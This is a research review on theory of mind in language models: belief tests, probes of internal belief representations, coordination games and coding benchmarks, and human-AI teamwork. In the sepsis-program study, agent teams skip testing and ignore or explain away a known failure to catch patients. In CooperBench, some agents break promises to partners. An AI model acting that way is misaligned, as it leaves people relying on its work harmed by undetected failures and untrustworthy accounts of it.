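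Both people and models named the original place more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". People often use "thinks" when somebody is wrong, and a learner can pick up that association from text. The wording affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but what David had seen affected people more than it affected any model.

*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that a model that accounted for all of the human effect would show that exposure to language could in principle produce it. These models fell short, but that doesn't show that exposure to language is insufficient, because a better learner might get more from the same text. The models also had to complete a sentence without reasoning first, so the results don't set a limit for current commercial systems. The results do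 show that models can learn some sensitivity to what a character has seen from text alone, though even the weaker models were trained on far more words than any child hears.

### Jason's fruit and Jason's films

Good scores on separate questions don't show that a model has a single theory connecting beliefs and desires to actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a theory without requiring it to resemble a human one.

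Researchers described a room with a box beside a character called Jason and a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and may dislike one of the fruits. He should take the box unless he believes it contains only fruit he dislikes and that the basket offers something better. The researchers asked GPT-4o what he would do in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. A model that uses beliefs, desires and effort fit GPT-4o's predictions better than any model that left one of them out. The test is fairly easy, since "box" is the right answer 85% of the time.

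Muchovej and colleagues then translated every case into a film festival. Jason can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and the genres take the place of the fruit. A system with a general theory should treat matching cases alike. The researchers also reversed the task, telling GPT-4o what Jason did and asking what he believed or wanted. The table shows how closely its answers in the two settings correlated, where 1 is perfect agreement:

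| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| **Jason's action** | 0.48 |
| **His beliefs** | 0.78 |
| **His desires** | 0.18 |
| **His beliefs and desires together** | 0.39 |

The last study compared predictions with explanations within each setting. If GPT-4o explains Jason's walk to the basket by a certain belief, it should also predict that walk when the prompt states that Jason has that belief. The researchers first used Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning, to work out which explanations would fit GPT-4o's own predictions. They then applied a more lenient test that accepted any explanation that would lead GPT-4o to predict the observed action. GPT-4o fell short of the required near-perfect agreement on both tests.

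This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not apply a single, consistent theory. Comparisons between settings are harder to interpret than comparisons within a setting, because waiting 85 minutes for a film and walking 50 steps may not be equally unpleasant. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules for rational choice, and people's answers might not match those rules almost perfectly either.

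They ran the tests in November 2024, on a version of GPT-4o from that May. They expect other models to fail too, but leave the question open. Later models reason before answering, which helped Claude with the changed stories, so the same correlations may not hold for them. But GPT-5's results on SimpleToM show that a later model can still state a belief and predict an action that doesn't fit it. Results from the fruit and film tests on current models would be a much better guide than another high score on Sally and Anne.

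### Beliefs inside the network

Researchers can also look for beliefs in the numbers that a network computes as it reads a story. Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang did this in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell whether a character would believe a statement about the story and whether an all-knowing observer would. The probe could distinguish the character's belief from the observer's, even when the character was wrong.

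A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To test whether the models used what the probe had found, Zhu and colleagues also shifted the models' internal activity in the directions it had identified. This substantially changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, so the activity affected their answers.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the steps in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object. Bob might fill a bottle with beer while Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers copied parts of a model's internal activity from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed as they had predicted. They found that the model works roughly as follows:

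1. It gives each character, object and content a tag that marks its order in the story, such as "first character" or "second object".
2. It stores the tags for Bob, the bottle and the beer together, at the word "beer".
3. When a question asks what Bob believes is in the bottle, it uses the tags for Bob and the bottle to find the matching content.
4. It then looks back to retrieve the word "beer" itself.

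If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another tag that links the two characters. It uses this tag to retrieve what Bob did and add it to its representation of Carla's beliefs.

Results like these make it hard to argue that the models answer such stories only from telltale words. They show that a model can keep one character's information apart from another's and use the right set, but not that it has a concept of belief. The same tags might help it keep track of who owns which object, and a link between Carla and Bob might amount to a rule that people who see an event can report it. Povinelli's objection about the apes could apply here too.

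Finding a representation of someone's belief inside a network would not show that the model uses it whenever it should. A useful next experiment would be to locate the activity that represents Mary's ignorance of the mould and change it to represent her as knowing about it. If the model then predicted that she would report the mould, and changed its judgement of her accordingly, it would be using the same internal state to answer all three questions. If only its answer about her awareness changed, that would explain how a model can correctly identify what Mary believes and still mispredict what she does next.

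## How language-model agents coordinate with each other

SimpleToM tests only whether a model can predict what Mary will do. An agent that works with her also has to choose its own action. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt one's own actions to them functional theory of mind. They argue that most theory of mind tests for language models are misleading because they measure only the literal kind.

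In their experiments, the measure of literal theory of mind is the percentage of the other player's moves that a model predicts correctly. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the points a player gives up by not playing as well as possible against this particular opponent or partner:

regret per round = Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ) / *T*

Here *r*ₜ is what the player earned in round *t*, *b*ₜ is what the best strategy against this opponent would have earned, and *T* is the number of rounds. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret each model would have had by always playing the best response to its own predictions. If that figure is low and the actual regret is high, the model predicted well but did not act on its predictions.

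### A hundred rounds of rock

Their simplest test is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that picks one move and repeats it for 100 rounds. A win scores 1 point, a tie scores 0 and a loss scores -1. If the opponent always plays rock, playing paper scores 1 point every round. A player who chooses at random averages 0, so their regret, the gap between their score and the best possible score, averages 1 point per round.

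| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B Chat** | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B Instruct** | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| **Simple learning program** | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B** | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 usually predicted the next move correctly but played only slightly better than a random player. The learning program, which only tracks what has happened and what has worked, did far better.

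The models may have made good predictions when asked but failed to use them when choosing a move. To test this, Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its opponent was about to play. It still had a regret of 0.24. When the prompt also stressed earning as much as possible, its regret fell to 0.15, but without the record of earlier rounds it rose to 1.28, worse than random play. The model seems to have relied on seeing which moves had won before, because it could not reliably work out the winning move from the payoffs. Since the prompt stated the opponent's move, none of these losses can come from failing to predict it.

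Functional theory of mind in this sense does not require theory of mind as psychologists use the term. The learning program does well on the functional definition without representing anyone's beliefs, and an opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs worth tracking. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they want to define the ability by the problem it solves. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent must behave as if it models what others know and want, updates those models, and uses them to decide. This is closer to the usual meaning but harder to test, since an agent that only predicts behaviour, without modelling minds, can often act the same way.

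### Reasoning models

The last row of the table reverses the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a small model trained to reason before it answers, played almost perfectly but predicted only 64% of its opponent's moves. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling. They asked for predictions separately from moves, so the model may have worked out the opponent's habit when choosing its own move but not when asked to predict the opponent's.

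The model did much worse against a tit-for-tat opponent, whose moves depend on the model's own. It predicted 39% of that opponent's moves and had a regret of 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the learning program. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the model predicted 89% of a tit-for-tat partner's moves but gave up 4.8 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the learning program.

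GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, seems to have the opposite weakness to Llama 2. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested it on a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins if both players choose the same place, and the hider wins if they choose different ones. The opponents were programs with theory of mind of order 0, 1 or 2, so the researchers knew what each one predicted GPT-5.4 would do.

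When GPT-5.4 had to estimate the opponent's expectation from earlier rounds, it chose the better place in 67% of 54 decisions. When the researchers supplied the real expectation, it did so in 96%. In a separate set of matches, its estimates of the opponent's expectations were less accurate than answering "fifty-fifty" every time. So GPT-5.4 could use its opponent's expectation but struggled to infer it. The comparison with Llama 2 is loose, because an opponent that learns is much harder to predict than one that always plays rock. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches, and GPT-5.4 could have chosen correctly by applying a simple rule to the supplied expectation.

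Against opponents of order 2, GPT-5.4 earned 9.0 more points per 50-round match as the hider when it was asked to state its opponent's strategy and likely next move before acting. As the seeker, it gained 1.7 points, which could be chance.

### Taking turns

Both of these games are competitive. The battle of the sexes is a coordination game in which each player prefers a different option, but both would rather match than not. When people play it repeatedly, they often take turns getting the option they prefer. As Riemer and colleagues recount, Elif Akata and her colleagues found that GPT-4 learned to alternate with a partner only when the prompt first made it predict the partner's next move.

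Riemer and colleagues tried the same prompt on Mixtral, paired with partners that never changed their choice. Mixtral predicted 97% of its partner's choices correctly and had those predictions in its prompt, but its regret was 2.08 points a round, compared with 2.06 without the prediction step. A prediction in the prompt evidently helps only if the model can work out how to respond to it.

### From the kitchen to Hanabi

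Longer games place more demands on an agent. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) has language models play Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games. Programs describe the situation to the models in words and carry out their choices. Two copies of GPT-4-turbo outscored agents trained by reinforcement learning in some Overcooked kitchens but fell short in others, such as the ring-shaped kitchen, where they scored 140 points and self-play agents scored 191. In Hanabi, the GPT-4-turbo pair averaged 13.3 of 25 points, while trained agents averaged about 24.

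Agashe and colleagues added two steps to the Hanabi agent. Before choosing an action, it wrote down what its partner's last move probably meant, and after choosing, it checked that the action was not a fatal mistake. Without the first step, its score fell to 10.3. Without both steps, it fell to 4.3, and the team lost all three lives in every game. Interpreting the partner's move helped, but the check seems to have helped more.

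The step for interpreting the partner also helped in Collab Escape, in which two players must repair generators while an adversary hunts them. One player sometimes has to lure the adversary away from the other. The success rate was 83% with the step and 50% without it. In Collab Capture, where the players can see each other and the target, they succeeded every time with or without the step, though a little faster with it. These figures come from three trials of each layout.

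Agashe and colleagues then took 66 situations from the games and asked models three questions about each: one about the surroundings, one about what the partner intended or needed, and one about the best next action. GPT-4-turbo answered over 80% of the first kind correctly and did well on the second, but no model reached 40% on the third. The third question, which an agent has to answer on every turn, is harder because it takes everything the other two require plus a plan.

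GPT-4-turbo coped well with an unfamiliar partner, averaging 15.0 points with an agent trained by off-belief learning at level 1 and 13.7 with a copy of itself. A self-play agent averaged 23.7 with a copy of itself but only 11.3 with the off-belief learning agent. Each average covers only three games, but the pattern makes sense, because a language model that has never trained with copies of itself has had no chance to develop a private code.

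### Hanabi with and without notes

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 17 models in teams of two to five. Models trained to reason mostly scored above 13 points and the others below 10. The best, such as o3 and Grok 3 mini, averaged 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Teams kept their points even if they lost all three lives. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

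The researchers varied how much help the agents got. In the Sherlock setting, the game software lists which cards each player could still be holding, given the hints so far. In the Mycroft setting, the agents must work this out themselves and write notes for their next turn. From Sherlock to Mycroft, scores fell by about 3.7 points each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok 3 mini and 1.2 for o3. An agent that has lost track of an earlier hint will misjudge what its partner knows, even if it would reason well from a correct record.

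But more information did not always help, and a model's Hanabi score depended partly on the prompt. Grok 3 mini played one five-player game ten times with each prompt. It averaged 14.5 points with a prompt from an earlier study, and 15.4 when that prompt's list of possible cards was removed. With the list restored, and with strategy advice and instructions to calculate the probabilities added, it averaged 16.1. DeepSeek R1 scored only 6 points in the earlier study but 14.2 with a simple prompt here.

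### Hints for one listener and not another

In Hanabi, everyone who hears a hint is on the same team, but Decrypto adds an eavesdropper. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the board game and keeps everything except the reasoning about other players as simple as possible.

Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for each digit, perhaps *bass*, *Zeus* and *takeoff*. Bob and an opponent, Eve, both hear the hints and guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but after each turn she learns which digit each hint stood for. If *lightning* and *Zeus* have both meant 3, she will expect the next hint about storms to mean 3 as well. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right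 twice, and win if they survive eight turns.

Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to someone who knows the keywords and obscure to someone who doesn't. Bob can do better by considering what Alice thinks Eve will infer, which is second-order theory of mind.

Language models did worse than people on key measures of play, and also worse than a program that only matches words by how similarly people use them. But that program's scores overstate how good a partner it is. Two players that use the same word-similarity data understand each other very well, even when one chooses from a long list of remote associations. If their data come from different sources, most such games end in miscommunication, because the players lack a shared private code like the one agents develop in self-play.

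Lupu and colleagues also turned the crayon-box test into a Decrypto task. Eve first guesses the keywords. In a separate prompt, the researchers reveal the keywords and ask what she thought they were before the reveal. In a third prompt, they ask what a second eavesdropper would think. Under lenient scoring, Eve passes if she doesn't name the real keywords, which no eavesdropper could have known before the reveal. Under strict scoring, she must repeat her earlier guess.

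Reasoning models did significantly worse on these theory-of-mind tests than older models. The 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the gaps in the models' theory of mind to those of children under five. The strict scoring is hard to pass because the model can't see its first answer when it responds to the second prompt, so it must work out what it would have said. Failing the lenient scoring is stronger evidence of a gap, because it means the model treats a player who doesn't know the secret as if they did.

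In a third test, Alice gives her hints and then predicts Eve's guess. If she expects Eve to get the code right, she should have given different hints. If Alice often makes this prediction, she is either wrongly assuming that Eve knows the keywords or not using what she knows about Eve when she chooses her hints.

### Adding a model of the partner

Developers have tried to close these gaps by giving agents a separate component for modelling others. Hypothetical Minds, an agent that Logan Cross and colleagues introduced in 2024, writes several plain-language guesses about another player's strategy. It checks each guess against what the player does next, keeps those that predict well, and plans around the best one.

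*ToM2Vec* uses lists of numbers instead of sentences. Its training works as follows:

1. Two copies of a language model play together, and each reasons in words before it acts.
2. The training program records the partner's internal activity at ten points in its reasoning, as ten lists of numbers.
3. The agent, which sees only its own side of the game, learns to produce ten lists as similar to these as possible.
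4. After training, the agent produces its ten lists on every turn without access to the partner's reasoning, and takes them into account as it reasons and acts.

The agent gets no reward for winning during this training. The table gives average Overcooked scores over three kitchens, all with Qwen3-8B:

| Version of the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| **No partner model** | 94.7 |
| **Prompt to think about the partner** | 96.4 |
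| **Trained to summarise the partner's reasoning in words** | 97.6 |
| **Agent that adapts to the partner's depth of reasoning** | 98.9 |
| **ToM2Vec** | 106.7 |
| **Told the partner's real intention and next action** | 117.7 |

Giving the agent perfect information about its partner added 23 points, and ToM2Vec added about half of that. Telling the model to think about its partner added less than 2 points. In Hanabi, ToM2Vec raised the score from 8.9 to 11.3, while the prompt raised it to 9.6. The agent also became better at answering questions about its partner. When it had to choose from six possible answers to what the partner thought the agent was trying to do, its accuracy rose from 42% to 52%.

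Words may work less well than a list of numbers because a sentence usually commits the agent to a single guess, while the numbers can represent several possibilities at once. An agent that treats an uncertain guess as a fact can act too soon, as Ana would if she went for the plate after Ben's first step.

Acting on bad guesses also seems to have hurt some agents in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026). Three agents had to supply food, medicine and security to city districts, whose health fell when anything ran short. Kostka and Chudziak tested five language models with and without two additions. The first had each agent write down what it expected the other agents to do, and the second had it record its own beliefs so that a logic program could check them for contradictions.

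GPT-4o kept the districts healthy whichever additions it had. Less capable models often predicted the other agents wrongly and coordinated badly as a result. Kostka and Chudziak conclude that these additions do not automatically improve coordination. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did best when predictions of the other agents were its only addition, so the harm did not depend only on how weak the model was. Llama's results varied a great deal.

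A partner model is therefore most likely to help when the partner's plans matter, the predictions are good, and the agent can use them to choose a better action. ToM2Vec meets these conditions in Overcooked, but its training requires access to a partner's reasoning. The training partner was a copy of the agent, so its reasoning was much like the agent's own. The benefit carried over to other models, but the average gain with Gemma 4 as the partner was only about 8 points.

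### Pairs of programmers

Partner modelling is one of several things that can go wrong when agents do practical work together. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents each add a feature to the same piece of software. They work on separate copies and can message each other, but neither can see the other's code. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same lines of code. The researchers then merge the two versions, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests.

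Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on only 25% of the 652 tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The single agent had the advantage of knowing both assignments and not having to merge anything, but a pair that communicated well could have shared the same information.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating. Messages made conflicting edits less common, especially when an agent began by stating its plan, but the pairs succeeded about as often without messages. Typically they agreed on who would edit which lines but not on how the code should behave. In one case, two agents divided the lines neatly but never discussed which values their code should use.

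Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a cause:

| Cause | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Expectation** | An agent heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out | 42% |
| **Commitment** | An agent did not do what it had promised, or left its partner no way to check | 32% |
| **Communication** | Agents left questions unanswered or did not share what the other needed | 26% |

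Only the first is a failure to model the partner, and some of those cases may be memory lapses in a long session. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that training also plays a part. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible with a stranger but unhelpful when a teammate reports on code the model can't see.

Newer models and better organisation have narrowed the gap. CooperBench (2026) published a rerun in May in which single GPT-5.5 agents succeeded on 56% of tasks and pairs on 51%. The pairs could now share code directly, so the improvement is not all due to the model. Sharing code also created a new problem. In 32% of pairs, both agents submitted identical code, which often meant that one feature had been lost.

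Pairs in which one agent led, with a shared task list and notes, succeeded on 61% of tasks. In a smaller test, removing the notes cut successes from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46. The lead helped mainly by combining the two features into one working program. Most of the remaining failures were programs that did not run, so the difficulty was in combining the parts rather than writing them.

Organisation made a similar difference with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Relic* (2026), a single agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a better-organised pair without a lead solved 28. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that two agents are better than one. *TeamBench* (2026) found that teams improve results on tasks where single agents struggle, but worsen them where single agents already do well.

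### When checking is nobody's job

Agents can also understand their teammates and communicate clearly, yet each leave an important job undone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which put the average at $1,445 or more.

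A single agent had to make this trade-off itself. In the teams, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The next table shows how the share of sepsis cases caught changed when a team replaced a single agent:

| Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | −59 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | −36 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | −35 |
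| **Claude Opus 4.1** | −5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | −1 |

The most capable model had the largest drop on this task but the smallest on another, so greater ability does not reliably narrow or widen the gap. Missing more cases also saved money, and the teams can be judged worse only because Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard. That standard seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal.

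The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that the program missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's. Each coder kept to its own part, as instructed.

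Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what the whole system had to achieve and give one coder the job of making sure that it did, with permission to change anyone's code. A coder who considered what the other seven had been told to do might have realised that none of them would check the whole program, but naming a safety lead makes that reasoning unnecessary.

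## How people and language-model agents work together

When a person and a language-model agent work together, the agent has to estimate what the person wants and knows, and the person forms a picture of what the agent knows, remembers and can do. Researchers call this mutual theory of mind.

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to book a restaurant for her father's birthday. He uses a wheelchair, which she mentioned to the assistant last week. The assistant might still have that conversation but consider only food and price, and book a table up a flight of stairs. Or it might keep nothing from earlier conversations and book the same table because Ana, assuming it remembers, doesn't mention the wheelchair again. The assistant misjudges what Ana needs in the first case, while in the second she is wrong about what it remembers. Making the assistant better at using what it knows about her would prevent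 only the first mistake. To prevent the second, Ana could repeat the information, or the assistant could ask whether anyone has trouble with stairs.

### A shared kitchen

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Shao Zhang and colleagues studied how people and AI agents reason about each other's thinking. They had 68 people play a real-time cooking game based on Overcooked with a language-model agent. The researchers varied whether the agent had a component for inferring what its partner was thinking and adjusting its strategy. They also varied who could send messages: both partners, only the person, only the agent, or neither.

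The theory-of-mind component made no significant difference to the team's score, but it helped people understand the agent and made them feel that the agent understood them. That feeling did not reflect better team performance here, and people who feel understood may check an agent's work less carefully.

Teams scored lower when both partners could send messages, and most participants thought that messaging added to their workload. This makes sense in a kitchen, where typing takes time away from cooking and each cook can see what the other is doing. Zhang and colleagues give no test statistic for the difference in scores in their main text, so it is hard to judge how reliable it is. The result is also weak evidence about tasks like Ana's booking, in which the assistant can't see what it needs to know.

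### Assistants that model their users

Several groups have since tested stronger models on more ordinary work. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether techniques that raise scores on story tests also help in conversation. Two of the techniques are prompts. One tells the model to foresee what may happen and reflect on it, and the other tells it to take the user's perspective. The remaining techniques train the model further on theory-of-mind problems.

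The table gives their results for GPT-4o. The first two columns of figures come from simulated conversations about exam questions and mental health, respectively. For the last column, people compared replies from all four versions, so a version no better than the others would come first 25% of the time.

| Version of GPT-4o | Exam questions right | Counselling score | Ranked first by people |
|---|---|---|---|
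| **Unchanged** | 83.2% | 7.37 | 21.9% |
| **Prompt to foresee and reflect** | 83.4% | 7.58 | 29.1% |
| **Prompt to take the user's perspective** | 82.6% | 7.58 | 26.5% |
| **Further training on stories** | 83.3% | 7.40 | 22.5% |

None of the techniques significantly improved exam answers, coding or document editing, but the prompts improved the counselling scores. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the scores for ethical conduct.

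The last column comes from a study of 100 people, some of whom ranked versions of GPT-4o and the rest versions of Llama. They discussed a problem such as a job crisis for three rounds, ranking the replies in each. The differences between versions were far from significant (*p* = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). But the top-ranked reply in each round continued the conversation, so nobody had a whole conversation with one version. The study was therefore unlikely to detect any benefit from a version that slowly built up a better picture of the user. People also judged only emotional support, so the finding about practical tasks comes only from simulated users.

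Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant on conversations instead of stories. It can ask the user a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. When it writes a draft, it goes through these steps:

1. It predicts how the user would reply to the draft.
2. If the predicted reply is dissatisfied, it revises the draft before showing anything, up to a fixed number of times.
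3. It shows the user the result and gets a real reply.
4. During training, a simulated user also replies to the discarded drafts, and the assistant learns to predict all these replies.

Accuracy on competition mathematics rose to 79.6%, from 74.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores fell when Zeng and colleagues kept the drafting and revising but removed the training in prediction, so drafting and revising do not explain all of the benefit. With the same reward, the training in prediction also reduced the number of replies users had to write, by 8% in coding tasks and 17% in writing tasks.

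An assistant can't predict a fact that only the user knows. If it guesses, revising the answer will make it more confident but not more correct, so the assistant should ask. Yet when the researchers encouraged the assistant to ask more questions, it did worse on all three kinds of task. Questions seem to help only when the assistant chooses them well, just as Ana's question was worth interrupting Ben for only while she was unsure.

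No people took part in this experiment. The simulated user was Qwen3-32B and the assistant was the smaller Qwen3-8B, so the assistant had the advantage of learning to predict a model from its own family. ToM2Vec had the same advantage in Overcooked.

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was tested with people. In it, a coding agent consults a second agent that only models the user. The second agent stores past sessions, summarises what the user wanted in each, and combines the summaries into a profile of the user's habits and preferences. If the user says "implement a web scraper", for example, the profile may show which software library they like.

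The researchers first tested it on 500 programming tasks with vague instructions. GPT-5 simulated users with 15 profiles drawn from real developers' sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 18.1% of the tasks alone and 59.7% with the second agent. The paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4%, a similar gain. Letting the coding agent search the old sessions itself helped much less, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the score from 18.7% to 14.4%. The coding agent evidently needed the second agent to work out what the old sessions implied about the user.

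Part of the gain may come from how the simulated users behave. Some answer only one question and may refuse to answer if the agent asks too many, so an agent that takes this into account gets more information. Real users can behave this way too, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that language models playing users tend to be too knowledgeable and too compliant.

In the study with people, 17 professional developers used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions outright and another 12% with changes. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show that the system helped them get more done. Some suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function, are good advice for almost any programmer and don't require a model of the individual developer.

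These results conflict less than they appear to, because the prompts that Gong and colleagues tested tell a model to think harder about a user it has just met, while ToM-SWE gives the coding agent facts about the user that it would otherwise lack. A model of the user seems to help most when it adds such facts, or when the assistant has practised using its predictions. The language models in these studies are all well behind the best ones now available, which may need less help to work out what a user wants but still lack any information they haven't been given.

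### Social perceptiveness in human groups

Older studies of how people work with one another provide evidence about the person's side of the partnership. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers call collective intelligence, explained over 40% of the variation in the groups' scores, about as much as general intelligence explains in individuals.

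They then looked for features of a group that went with a high score on this factor:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with collective intelligence |
|---|---|
| **Uneven speaking turns** | −0.41 |
| **Average social perceptiveness** | 0.26 |
| **Proportion of women** | 0.23 |
| **Intelligence of the cleverest member** | 0.19 |
| **Average intelligence of the members** | 0.15 |

Social perceptiveness is skill at reading other people's mental states. Woolley and colleagues measured it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The women scored higher than the men, which seems to explain most of the link with the proportion of women. A correlation of 0.26 is modest and means that social perceptiveness accounts for about 7% of the differences between groups.

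Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, tested 68 groups of four. Some groups sat around a table, while others communicated only by text and didn't know who their partners were. The correlation between eyes-test scores and group performance was 0.53 face to face and 0.55 by text, so the test must measure something more general than reading faces. This could be theory of mind, but it could also be vocabulary or general ability, since the answers are words for complex mental states and Engel and colleagues reported no intelligence scores. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) adds that many people score near the maximum, so the test distinguishes poorly between them.

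Collective intelligence is also in dispute. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies containing 19 separate samples. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but independent researchers had always failed at least in part. In one set of independent studies, by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, the members' average intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted their scores better than one.

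This doesn't refute the link with social perceptiveness, but it means that most of the evidence for the link comes from one research network. Those studies are also correlational, so they don't show that making a group more perceptive would improve its performance.

### Who works well with an AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tested whether theory of mind also helps people work with a language model. Their 667 participants answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with access to either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each person's ability separately for working alone and working with AI, adjusting for question difficulty.

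Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* reports that people working alone got about 56% of the questions right, while GPT-4o got 71% and Llama 39%. Access to GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama raised it by 23. The gain from Llama is surprising because Llama did worse alone than people did. People may have been able to tell which of Llama's answers made sense and ignore the rest. They may also have spent longer on a question once they had something to discuss it with.

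People who were better at inferring and adapting to another's perspective performed better when working with AI, but not when working alone. The researchers do not give the size of this effect in their summary. The lack of a difference in solo work suggests that the effect isn't due only to intelligence or effort, which should help in both conditions. Skill at writing clear instructions could still explain it, since that would help only with a partner.

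Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's responses varied with moment-to-moment changes in how much a person took the AI's perspective. This suggests that the benefit does not come only from stable differences between people. According to the university's account, some participants opened with "Help me answer this question" but didn't include the question, apparently forgetting that the chatbot couldn't see their screen. Others said they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation fit for a twelve-year-old, which gave the chatbot useful information about them.

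Riedl concludes that people need no special skill for AI, only "good old-fashioned soft skills", but this claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Including the question requires only the third of Wellman and Liu's steps, understanding that someone who hasn't looked doesn't know. Most people can do this with one another by the age of five. They may fail with a chatbot because they misunderstand what information it has access to. If so, a minute of instruction might help more than empathy.

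An agent could also help the people in a team keep track of one another. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes one that reads a team's messages and builds a Bayesian model of what each member thinks the others know. The resulting measure of theory of mind predicted how well individuals and teams performed. The researchers then simulated how the agent might have improved the results by stepping in, but they did not test this with people.

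### Treating the agent as a person

People naturally think of a chatbot as someone who knows some things and not others. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) warns against taking this too far. It argues that people attribute to AI systems mental states the systems don't have, while the systems build statistical models of people without understanding minds. Good collaboration requires people and AI systems to adapt to each other, and pretending that the AI has theory of mind may make this harder.

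The warning seems right about some attributions and wrong about others. Thinking "It hasn't seen the question" is useful whether or not a language model really has knowledge, because it leads a user to paste in the question. Attributions mislead people when they assume everything that would follow if the model were human. A human colleague who knows that Mary is unaware of the mould in the crisps will almost certainly expect her to buy them, but the models tested on SimpleToM often didn't. A manager who judged such a model as she would judge a new employee would trust it with decisions it could not make reliably.

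Ana also can't predict from her knowledge of people what a language model will remember. A human assistant who has worked with her for a year will probably remember that her father uses a wheelchair, or admit to having forgotten. A language model may have no record of their earlier conversations or a complete one, depending on how its developers built it, and Ana needs to know which.

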